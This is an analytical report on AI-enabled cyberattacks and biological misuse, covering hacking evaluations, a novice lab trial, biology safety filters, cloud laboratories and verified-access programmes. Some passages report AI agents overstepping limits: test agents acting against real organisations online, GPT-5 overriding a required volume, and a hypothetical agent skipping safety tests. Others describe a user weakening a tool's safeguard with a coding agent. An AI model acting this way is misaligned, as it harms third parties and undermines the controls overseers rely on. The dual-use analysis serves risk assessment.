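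The lack of a security team may matter most. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the older of the two models, found that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evading detection, almost the same as its predecessor's 51%. It did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The NCSC likewise finds that today's attacking agents are "noisy" and easy to detect, but warns that future ones may not be. Detection protects a victim only if somebody responds in time. If a theft starts at midnight and takes three hours, an alert that staff read at nine comes too late to stop it.

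AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the public can't expect the same help from the released versions. This protection weakens as open models catch up, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's monitoring. In 2025 open models were six to ten months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, and the gap has since narrowed, according to AISI. AISI does not assume that open models will match the most recent advances as quickly.

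Testing agents can also cause harm. On 28 July 2026, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. It had run one hacking challenge 122 times, and in ten of those runs (8%) agents had taken a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations on the internet. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. These incidents were errors rather than misuse, but they are direct evidence that agents can get into some real systems, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords.

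### More known flaws, and the few that attackers exploit

AI has made it much easier to find vulnerabilities, the software flaws that let intruders in. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project, whose software runs most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand in a single month. The French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that the number recorded that year had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and finds that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of the flaws.

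About 98,600 of the 100,000 flaws have not contributed to any known attack. But the share of flaws that were exploited stayed at about 1.4% while the total more than doubled, so the number of exploited flaws would have risen from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026.

This seems to conflict with the NCSC's statement in early November that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise with discovery. The two may measure different things. One exploited flaw can lead to a single break-in or to ten thousand, so the number of exploited flaws is a poor guide to the number of victims. It is also too early to know what attackers will do with flaws that became public in October.

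Old flaws may be a bigger problem than new ones. None of the weaknesses used in the AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC has seen since September were new. Agents search more thoroughly than people do, and within minutes can find a forgotten password that might have gone unnoticed for years. The number of organisations that have left old flaws open is therefore a better guide to the risk of C than the yearly total of flaws.

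Some attackers use agents to look for new flaws. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, whose agents searched security products and network equipment around the clock. One automated search found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month. The group targeted roughly 50 organisations and broke into several, including an education company and a retailer.

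### From stolen data to stopped services

An intruder who controls a network can often choose between C and D. To illustrate the extortion case of August 2025, Anthropic published a simulated version of the report the criminal's agent wrote after a break-in. The report lists encrypting the whole network and destroying the backups among the intruder's options. The criminal chose instead to threaten to publish the data. Encrypting a hospital's network and destroying its backups would have turned a case of C into a case of D, and would have required little additional skill.

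Cutting off electricity is usually harder, because an attacker has to reach and understand the equipment that controls physical processes. The hackers who cut power in Ukraine in December 2015 first spent months inside the electricity companies' networks. Agents may shorten that work, and Mythos Preview's three successes on the Cooling Tower range suggest that they can attack industrial systems. But the range involved only seven steps and no active defenders, and the equipment in a real power station varies far more.

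In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the intruders broke into an energy company and claimed that they could remotely control the current of car chargers in customers' homes. Changing the load of many chargers at once could in principle strain a local grid. However, extortionists have a strong incentive to exaggerate, and even real access to the chargers would not prove that they could cause a disruption.

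Past attacks that did not rely on AI agents give a better idea of what D costs:

| Attack | What stopped | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power companies, 2015 | Electricity for about 225,000 customers, for up to six hours | No agreed total |
| WannaCry in the English health service, 2017 | Computers at many hospitals, with about 19,000 appointments cancelled | £92 million (about $120 million), according to the British health department |
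| NotPetya, 2017 | Shipping, drug production and other business worldwide | About $10 billion, according to a White House estimate |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Insurance claims and payments for much of US medicine, for weeks | About $3.1 billion in 2024, according to its owner, UnitedHealth |

The three attacks with a known total cost are all level 4 on the MIT scale, one level above the hospital shutdown used earlier to place D. This doesn't show that level 4 is typical, because governments and companies are more likely to add up the costs of an attack when it is exceptionally large.

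For an outage without an agreed total, the severity can be approximated as:

cost = customers × hours without service × cost per customer-hour

The Ukrainian outage amounted to at most 1.35 million customer-hours. At an assumed $10 per customer-hour, it cost no more than $13.5 million, which is level 3. Any price between 74 cents and $74 gives the same level, so the assumption needn't be precise. Duration has a larger effect. If the same customers had been without power for a week, the cost would have been $378 million, which is level 4. The actual cost would probably have been higher, since food spoils and pumps and heating fail as an outage continues.

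Deaths are harder to count, because patients in a disrupted hospital might have died anyway. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) compared US hospitals hit by ransomware with other hospitals, and estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021. The estimate leaves out patients with other insurance. At $14.2 million per death, the loss is roughly $600 million to $950 million.

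The Change Healthcare attack was a case of both C and D, since the criminals also took data on about 190 million people. UnitedHealth paid a ransom of $22 million, less than 1% of what the attack cost it, so ranking extortion cases by the size of the demand would put the most damaging ones far too low.

Agents could make such attacks more frequent. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks but not change attackers' goals. Most criminals want money, which they can often get just by stealing data. But gangs also shut down hospitals for money, so D doesn't require a hostile state. The NCSC's chief executive has warned that Britain will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief*.

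### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

AI models that find security flaws could make networks safer or more dangerous, depending on whether defenders or attackers find the flaws first. Disagreement about which outcome is more likely is partly about this timing.

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that AI helps attackers more than defenders for now. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) sets out the reasoning. A break-in either works or doesn't, and agents do well when they can try something, see the result and try again. Defence rarely has such a clear test, since a quiet day may mean that the defences worked or that nobody attacked. Mistakes also do more harm to defenders, because an agent that blocks the wrong connection may shut down the business it was protecting. A person therefore has to approve many defensive actions, which delays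 them.

Guru and colleagues expect a difficult transition but believe that defenders will benefit more than attackers in the long run. Their main reason is that developers can use AI to find flaws before they release a program. Defenders also have lawful access to the source code and the layout of the network, which attackers have to discover. Anthropic sells models to defenders and so has an interest in this conclusion, but some independent evidence supports it. Over two weeks, AISI had several models search a test version of its own research platform for configuration errors, and found and fixed several real ones. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes further uses in detecting intruders and automating the response to them.

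The risk from these attacks depends heavily on how quickly organizations install fixes for software flaws. Suppose that attackers used to need 60 days to exploit a newly published flaw, and that a hospital needs 30 days to test and install the fix, so it is protected a month before they can attack. If agents cut the attackers' time to two days, the hospital is exposed for 28 days, even if AI also helped the developer write the fix in an hour. To benefit from fixes being written faster, the hospital has to install them faster, which may mean taking a scanner or a ward's computers out of service.

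This makes Chismon's argument more convincing for essential services than for software companies, at least over the next few years. A web company can often update its systems several times a day and undo a bad change within minutes. Hospitals and power stations run old equipment that they can't easily restart, and a failed update may be as harmful as an attack. The transition will therefore probably take longest for the organisations whose failure would cause threat D.

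The NCSC also says that standard security practice could prevent nearly everything it has seen so far. If so, a small hospital could reduce its risk considerably by removing old accounts, installing overdue fixes and keeping backups that an intruder can't reach, without waiting for AI defenders. Backups help much more against disruption (D) than against theft (C), because they can restore a service but can't undo a theft.

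## Biological misuse: how much AI assistance adds to a person's abilities

Unlike a cyber attack, releasing a dangerous pathogen (threat E) takes laboratory work. Robots can now run some experiments, but people still do most of this work by hand. An assessor can therefore start by looking at how much better a person does in the laboratory with AI than without it.

### Novices, experts and hands-on skill

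AI can help a novice reproduce what specialists already know how to do. An expert gains only if AI speeds up the work or makes something new possible. Help for novices mainly raises the likelihood of E, because more people could attempt it. Help for experts could also raise its severity, if they made a pathogen worse than those found in nature.

Evidence about how much AI helps novices is a poor guide to how much it helps experts, and vice versa. A model that explains textbook methods clearly could help a novice a great deal without helping an expert at all. Someone who can't yet keep cells alive in a dish has no use for a model that finds the flaw in an advanced experimental design.

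Keeping cells alive depends on *tacit knowledge*, which people learn through practice and find hard to put into writing. Someone can correctly describe how to avoid contaminating a sample and still contaminate it. Researchers therefore test laboratory work separately from written answers, and the two kinds of test have produced very different results.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of novices in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together represent the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used no dangerous pathogens and kept the tasks separate, so nobody practised the whole process.

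The study randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. The laboratory was fully equipped, but participants received a goal for each task and no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

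The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

risk ratio = completion rate with AI ÷ completion rate without AI = 5.2% ÷ 6.6% = 0.79

A ratio above 1 would mean that the AI group did better. The results for each task were:

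| Task | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
| Growing cells | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |
| All three central tasks | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |

Every interval includes 1, so chance could explain any of these differences. The strongest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. But Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several tasks at once, which raises the odds that a result looks significant by chance.

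The AI group also got further with tasks that people didn't finish. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a person who gets stuck early also misses every later step.

The models were least helpful with DNA assembly, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI made their first request for materials sooner than people without it, but did not make a correct request any sooner. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense if much of the difficulty was in learning tacit skills that are easier to pick up by watching someone.

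### What the trial cannot rule out

The finding of "no significant difference" does not show that AI made no difference, because only nine people finished, which left very little to compare. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Subject experts and skilled forecasters, whom they surveyed separately, expected 12% and 27%.

Because only 6.6% of people finished without AI, the trial had just a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would raise the completion rate to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17%.

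The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial. The results suggest that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit for the three central tasks happens to be the same.) The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helped. For these people, tasks and AI models, a small benefit is more likely than none, and a tripling is unlikely.

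Small benefits could compound over a long project. If AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42 at each of three successive tasks, the chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of 1.42³, or about 2.9. An effect that large is unlikely given the trial's results, since the upper limit of the interval for the three central tasks is 2.62, but a smaller cumulative effect would fit the data.

The age of the models is a bigger limitation than the number of participants. The AI group used models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate or applying it to models that work with better tools. Participants may also have got less from the models than practised users would; 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model.

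In other respects the trial was easier than a real attempt. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into a complete project. Neither completion rate is therefore an estimate of a novice's chance of making a dangerous pathogen.

### Novices at a computer

AI made a much larger difference in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, roughly a 3.4-fold increase. The paper's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds rather than of accuracy rates.

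Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On a virology test, they scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices without AI. On a molecular biology test, experts scored 32.5% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. The experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so these results don't show that a novice with AI can match an expert who also has it.

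The best model working alone scored 49.2% on that molecular biology test, almost twice the score of novices who had help from models. The novices often got less out of the models than the models could provide, and the same may have happened in the laboratory.

The two studies used largely the same generation of models, so better AI does not explain the difference in their results. A more likely explanation is that they measured different things. A computer test scores only the answer, which a novice can copy from a model without understanding it, while a person in a laboratory still has to make the experiment work.

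The amount of time people have probably matters too. AI gave no clear advantage on one of Zhang and colleagues' eight problem sets, a virology design task. People scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, but they had also left out part of the instructions by mistake, so this result is less reliable than the others. If AI helps mainly by finding the right information, its advantage should shrink when people already have that information or have eight weeks to search for it.

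Suppose that to succeed, a novice must know the right method and have the manual skill to carry it out. Suppose also that after eight weeks, 70% of novices with only the internet know the method, compared with 90% of those who also have AI, but only 10% of each group have the manual skill. The success rate would then be 7% without AI and 9% with it, a difference of one or two people in a trial the size of Hong's. If robots did the manual work, the same gain in knowledge would mean 20 more successes per hundred people instead of two.

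### Five cases of research by working scientists

Both studies tested novices, and a trial in which experts attempt dangerous work would be hard to justify. Some evidence about experts comes from how they already use AI. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic described five cases in which working scientists used Claude for *dual-use* research, which could be used for both good and harm.

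| Subject of the research | What Claude was used for | What the safety filter did |
|---|---|---|
| Altering a mosquito-borne virus, at a military institute | A grant application, and later editing of research documents | Blocked the application |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Planning studies, analysing data and editing | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models |
| How relatives of the smallpox virus resist the immune system | A complete grant application, in about an hour | Allowed it |
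| Animal venoms, with the stated aim of developing medicines | A catalogue of venom molecules and software to optimise them | Allowed nearly all of it |
| Redesign of toxins, for a national research programme | Computer design work and progress reports | Allowed nearly all of it |

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries because identifying them could endanger them.

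The company inferred from the first case that "highly concerning" research was under way at the facilities involved, and later documents convinced it that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. In the second case, it thought the research group probably had samples of the virus, although the plan was at a very early stage. It concluded that scientists linked to states of concern want American models enough to get round its controls, but it declined to conclude that Claude was bringing a biological attack closer.

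The scientists' secrecy is weaker evidence of bad intent than it might seem. Anthropic doesn't offer its service in the regions they worked in, so even a cancer researcher there would have to hide their location to use Claude. In the fifth case, the scientist told Claude to keep the identity of a toxin vague in progress reports. A secret weapons project might do that, but so might a laboratory protecting unpublished work.

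The cases are also weak evidence of how much AI adds to a person's abilities. Anthropic judged that Claude's help in the bird flu case was mostly clerical. The grant application produced in an hour is more impressive, because it covered the hypothesis, experimental design and statistics, which would normally take a scientist much longer. But the applicant may well have been able to write it without AI, and a good application does not mean the experiment would succeed.

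To see how common such work was, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, but the company doesn't say how many.

Anthropic's own tests suggest that the risk from expert users is growing. Its 2025 models tested well below the level at which AI could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but the company says it can no longer give that assurance for current models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that Claude Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could significantly increase a malicious user's abilities. Outsiders have little way to check such judgements. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique on the forum LessWrong,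 objects that the company's assessment of a related model, Mythos 5.1, relies largely on subjective evidence and that Anthropic has disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks.

### Why a filter cannot detect intent

The filters in these cases are *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that flag dangerous requests and answers. A classifier's only input is the text, so if a vaccine researcher and a weapons developer send the same request, it has to block both or allow both.

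This happens often in biology. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. The smallpox-related application in the third case was about weakening a virus, but knowing how a virus resists the immune system is just as useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen that resistance.

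A company could ask users what their research is for, but they may lie, and people who openly state a harmful purpose are usually less sophisticated. Some users may not know what their research is for. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

Even when harmful requests look different from honest ones, they can be so rare that a filter flags mostly honest requests. Suppose one biology request in 100,000 has a harmful purpose, and a filter catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It will flag about 1,050 honest requests for every harmful one it catches. A stricter filter would catch more harmful requests but also block more honest ones.

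When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its filter sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model, which caused a backlash among AI researchers, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. An update on 7 August 2026 reduced this rerouting by about 85% in the company's tests. The filter still restricts virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the update helps students and doctors most. Anthropic says the new filter still generally catches dangerous requests, but gives no figure for how many it misses.

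Filters can also be inconsistent. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a researcher describes a week in which Claude Opus refused to answer a question about the structure of DNA but freely discussed the genetics of dangerous viruses. The researcher and a colleague then asked several models about a laboratory method for finding microbes in patients' samples. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while its predecessor and all the open models answered. The colleague, an expert in the method, scored the best open models' answers at 85% and the older Opus's at 75%.

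The test used one question and one grader, so it doesn't reliably rank the models. It does show how a refusal can inconvenience an honest scientist without keeping the information from anyone else, since one of the two top-rated answers from open models cost five cents.

### Verified access and its cost to science

Because text alone is not enough, AI companies have begun to check who is asking. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply on behalf of their organisation. The research must fit the organisation's mission, and the organisation may use the models only for the work in its approved application. It must also name someone to watch for misuse by its staff, and must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours.

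Anthropic has a similar programme that loosens its models' filters for verified life scientists. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the company's most capable model for biology, which only vetted organisations can use.

The main argument for such programmes is that they give a company evidence beyond what is in the request itself. A company that knows which laboratory is asking can check whether the question fits the laboratory's work and hold someone responsible if things go wrong. It can then loosen the filter for thousands of legitimate scientists without loosening it for everyone. Anthropic concludes from the venom and toxin cases that such programmes are the only safe way to offer its strongest biological capabilities.

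Verification would exclude most novices with harmful intentions, since they have no laboratory to vouch for them. It is weaker against experts. The people in the five cases were working scientists, and some had the credentials that a verification programme requires. Rules on monitoring staff matter as much as the initial identity check, because a trusted employee can also be dangerous. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

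These checks are also voluntary for AI companies. In *Anthropic report*, a commentary on the five cases, the physician Gounder (2026) points out that there are no legal guardrails against such use. Gounder credits Anthropic with blocking "five concerning chats", which is too generous, because the filter let through most of the work in three of the cases and the company banned accounts only afterwards.

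Access restrictions also hinder legitimate research. A large university can appoint someone to monitor access and accept the legal liability that OpenAI's terms place on the customer. A small company, a student without a supervisor's support or a scientist in an excluded country may not be able to. Verification also takes time to set up. When Anthropic offered 10,000 free and discounted subscriptions to scientists in August 2026, it still limited those in biology and chemistry to its weaker Opus models, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*.

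As a rough calculation, suppose that restrictions take one hour a month from each of 100,000 biologists, and that an hour is worth $50. The restrictions would then cost $60 million a year. At $14.2 million per life, a pathogen that killed a million people would do $14.2 trillion of harm, so the restrictions would justify their cost if they lowered the yearly chance of such an event by about 1 in 240,000.

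The result depends heavily on how the delays affect medicine. If slower research also led to 100 more deaths a year because treatments arrived later, the total cost would be nearly $1.5 billion and the required reduction about 1 in 10,000. Nobody has measured the costs or the benefits well. The benefit also shrinks as open models improve, while honest scientists still have to go through the checks to use the best models.

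## Laboratories that agents can run

The 153 novices in the biology trial did all their laboratory work by hand, which may be one reason AI helped them so little. In a cloud laboratory, robots do much of that work, carrying out experiments that customers order through software. An agent connected to such a laboratory can run an experiment, read the result and decide what to try next, rather than only give advice.

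### Six rounds of experiments in Boston

OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a project of this kind. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory in Boston that belongs to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to find a cheaper way of making proteins from the contents of broken-open cells, without growing living ones. The test protein glows green and is harmless. Each round had four steps:

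1. GPT-5 chose the ingredients and amounts for a batch of mixtures, laid out on plastic plates with 384 small wells each.
2. Software checked that the robots could carry out the design, and turned it into instructions for them.
3. The robots combined the ingredients, left them to react and measured the glow, which shows how much protein each mixture had made.
4. The measurements went back to GPT-5, which looked for patterns, wrote notes on them and designed the next batch.

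Over six months the project tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. The cost of a gram of protein fell 40%, from $698, the best published result, to $422.

People still did a good deal of the work. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the technical paper on the project, give enough detail to divide it up:

| Task | Who or what did it |
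|---|---|
| Setting the goal | People |
| Designing mixtures and interpreting results | GPT-5 |
| Checking that a design could run | Software that people had written |
| Writing the robots' procedures | Ginkgo's staff |
| Mixing, incubating and measuring | Robots |
| Suggesting new ingredients | GPT-5 |
| Buying, preparing and loading ingredients | People |
| Correcting ingredients that the robots dispensed unevenly | People, after GPT-5 noted inconsistent results |
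| Improving the DNA and the cell extract | People |
| Final tests in small tubes | People |

Only two of the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed in the six rounds had fundamental flaws. In one design, the model tried to override a required volume to make room for other ingredients. In the other, a unit conversion error left every well with nothing but two sugars. This 0.4% error rate covers only designs that had passed the software check. The team had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as needed, because some would fail.

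GPT-5 also seems to deserve only part of the credit for the 40%. The saving depends on two quantities:

cost per gram = cost of a litre of mixture ÷ grams of protein per litre

The earlier record was $698 a gram ($1,676 a litre ÷ 2.4 grams a litre), and the new one is about $422 ($1,283 ÷ 3.04). Of the $393 saved on each litre, roughly $65 came from cheaper chemicals. The rest came from using less DNA and cell extract, the most expensive ingredients. The robots added a standard amount of each to every mixture, so people had apparently set those amounts. If the new recipe had kept its yield with the old amounts of DNA and extract, it would have cost about $530 a gram, 24% below the earlier record.

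Even the yield was only partly GPT-5's work. Halfway through, staff switched to a better extract and DNA design. At about the same time, they gave the model internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the earlier record. Results improved sharply in the next round, but the project wasn't designed to show which change was responsible.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can plan thousands of experiments and learn from them, but much weaker evidence that it can run a laboratory. It also covered only one easy type of work. When the team tried one of the new recipes on 12 other proteins, only six reached amounts visible in a standard test. Growing a virus takes living cells, which are harder to handle than a chemical mixture, but robots are getting better at handling cells too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that BioMARS,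 a system in which agents direct a two-armed robot, grew cells about as well as people do by hand.

### General-purpose models that design proteins

GPT-5 only adjusted a recipe for a protein that already existed. Designing new proteins used to require specialised models trained on biological data. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models can do this by reasoning and writing code. OpenAI had GPT-6.2 design small proteins to bind to five target proteins, and laboratory tests found evidence of binding to all five.

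Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) bound their target, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work. The specialised model RFdiffusion achieved 19% in its original paper, but the experiments were separate, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Specialised models also helped GPT-6.2 by filling in the amino acids for its three-dimensional shapes and choosing which designs to test. In a second experiment, the task was to rewrite the parts of existing antibody-like proteins that attach to a target. Of the 182 redesigned sequences, 128 (70%) bound, so modifying a working protein is evidently much easier than designing one from scratch.

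Agents can also run the specialised models themselves. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview a written guide to how such projects work, then left them to design proteins for 16 targets. Each project took 24 to 48 hours, and no person made any of the design decisions. Anthropic bought the physical work as a service from two outside companies, which produced every design exactly as Claude delivered it and measured the results. They got usable measurements for 15 targets, and Claude's designs worked for 14 of them.

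A protein that attaches to a target may be the start of a medicine, but it is a long way from a pathogen, which has to survive, multiply and spread. Models are also unreliable at planning more ordinary laboratory work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether they can design pieces of DNA and write workable instructions for assembling them. GPT-6 Astra, at its highest setting, passed about 27% to 43% of the time, depending on the measure. An honest scientist can catch the failures by trying again, and each attempt costs only about $2 in computation, but any failure that reaches the laboratory wastes materials and time.

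### Three kinds of autonomous misuse

Discussions of autonomous misuse tend to confuse three situations: a malicious customer directs an agent, an agent splits a harmful project into orders that look harmless, or an agent pursues a dangerous result that nobody asked for. There are no publicly known cases of any of these in biology, but that is more reassuring for some of the situations than for others.

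When a malicious customer directs an agent, the customer supplies the harmful goal, and the agent plans the experiments and deals with the laboratory. Anthropic's protein project shows that this arrangement works for lawful research. The nearest thing to a harmful version is five working scientists' use of Claude for dual-use research, but none of these is a recorded case of an agent running dangerous experiments for a customer.

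Splitting a project into separate orders could hide its purpose, because each supplier sees only its own part. The purpose might be obvious from all the orders together, but usually nobody can see them all. Kevin Esvelt of MIT raises the possibility of splitting orders in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese article on new US rules for synthetic DNA. People could attempt this without AI, and an agent would mainly save them labour. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a successful attempt would look like ordinary business to everyone involved.

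Strictly speaking, it isn't misuse when an agent pursues a dangerous result nobody asked for. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an agent skips safety tests on cells to save time and goes straight to tests on animals. According to *Behavioral Red Teaming*, most earlier research assumed a malicious human. That paper instead tests whether agents adopt dangerous biological aims on their own.

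Agents have done unrequested harm outside biology, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. The known incidents in laboratories are much milder. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a roadmap for automated research, mentions unintended actions that disclosed personal information. On a tiny scale, GPT-5 similarly set aside a limit that stood in the way of its design when it tried to override a required volume. This produced one flawed plate, and the team changed the software to prevent a repeat. With a contagious organism, a team might not get the chance to learn from its first mistake.

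### Advice, agency and who gains most

*AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a 2026 position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that people who debate biological risk often confuse advice with *executable agency*, the ability to carry out the work. An agent connected to equipment can do some of that work, but only if the equipment accepts instructions and returns clear results.

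The paper argues that today's agents are good at long plans and at directing software and robots, but still struggle with tacit manual skills, unclear physical results and open-ended troubleshooting. They therefore help most in a facility already built to remove those difficulties, which a well-funded group might have but a lone novice does not. The paper concludes that well-funded non-state groups and some forms of attack on agriculture deserve more attention than the familiar story of a chatbot that turns an amateur into a bioterrorist.

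The Ginkgo project fits this argument well. GPT-5 chose from a menu of permitted ingredients and volumes, while experienced staff wrote the procedures and handled problems with the materials. The argument also has some historical support. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) points out that the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes had trouble coordinating large teams in secret. If agents and robots replaced many of those people, a group with money but few trusted members would gain a lot.

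The weak point in the paper's conclusion is that a novice may not need to own a facility. Cloud laboratories let customers use equipment they could never afford to buy. If one accepted any customer and any experiment, the novice's lack of manual skill would matter much less. How far the conclusion holds therefore depends partly on these laboratories' rules, as well as on what agents can do.

Others worry more about what happens before anyone reaches a laboratory. Researchers used to divide the risk between chatbots, which helped novices learn existing methods, and biological design tools, which helped experts create something new. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a paper by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black published by the research organisation GovAI, argues that agents blur this division. An agent can operate a design tool for someone who doesn't understand it, alter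 the tool, or help build a new one. In a small case study, a colleague with no background in biology used a coding agent to weaken a safety measure in one tool. The researchers consider the risk from this low, because other public tools already perform better, and the colleague was an experienced AI engineer.

Later evidence suggests that trying to rebuild such tools is cheap. In *ReproBAIT* (2026), coding agents tried to reproduce three published tools, at an average of about $21 per attempt. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* by SecureBio, an outside group that tests AI models for biological risk, found that OpenAI's model excelled at this kind of task.

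Cheap programming may not be enough, though, because the tools also need data. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 with current hardware. The public database of protein structures it learned from cost about $12 billion and took decades to assemble. Agents can reduce the training cost further, but they can't replace the experiments that produced the database. If a harmful tool needs data that nobody has collected or released, that gap protects the public more than any safeguard in the software. The researchers think data may be a strong bottleneck but are unsure how often it is one.

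The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop advanced AI, shares the concern about combinations. Its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* argues that testing an agent and a design tool separately can miss what they can do together. The Forum expects agents to let non-experts use tools that once required training in both biology and computing, and to help experts search through far more designs. It also warns that harmful work may become harder to notice or interrupt as people take less part in it. RAND, an American research organisation, has begun to test part of this by measuring how well seven agents choose biological tools and use two of them. The Forum thinks the results show that agents can already handle the early steps.

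These positions conflict less than they seem to. GovAI and the Forum mostly describe work on a computer, where agents are strongest, while the ICML paper covers the physical work that follows. If design becomes easy and physical work stays hard, controls on the physical work do the most good. Both Righetti and colleagues and the ICML paper recommend stronger screening of DNA orders. The remaining disagreement is about novices. The Forum says agents may significantly expand what non-experts can do, while the ICML paper predicts that the barriers will fall mainly for groups with facilities. More trials with people in laboratories, using current agents and robots, would help settle this.

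### What the law requires

Four controls apply at the point where a design becomes a physical object. In the United States, only some of them are compulsory, and only for some people:

| Control | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders and buyers | Required for purchases by federally funded life scientists, in stages until October 2027; otherwise voluntary |
| Customer checks at cloud laboratories | Voluntary for ordinary work |
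| Human sign-off on experiments that agents design | No general requirement |
| Logs | Certified DNA suppliers must keep records for at least eight years; records of what agents and robots do are generally voluntary |

Older rules still apply to the most dangerous materials. Anyone in the US who holds certain listed pathogens or toxins has to register with the government, whether people or robots do the experiments.

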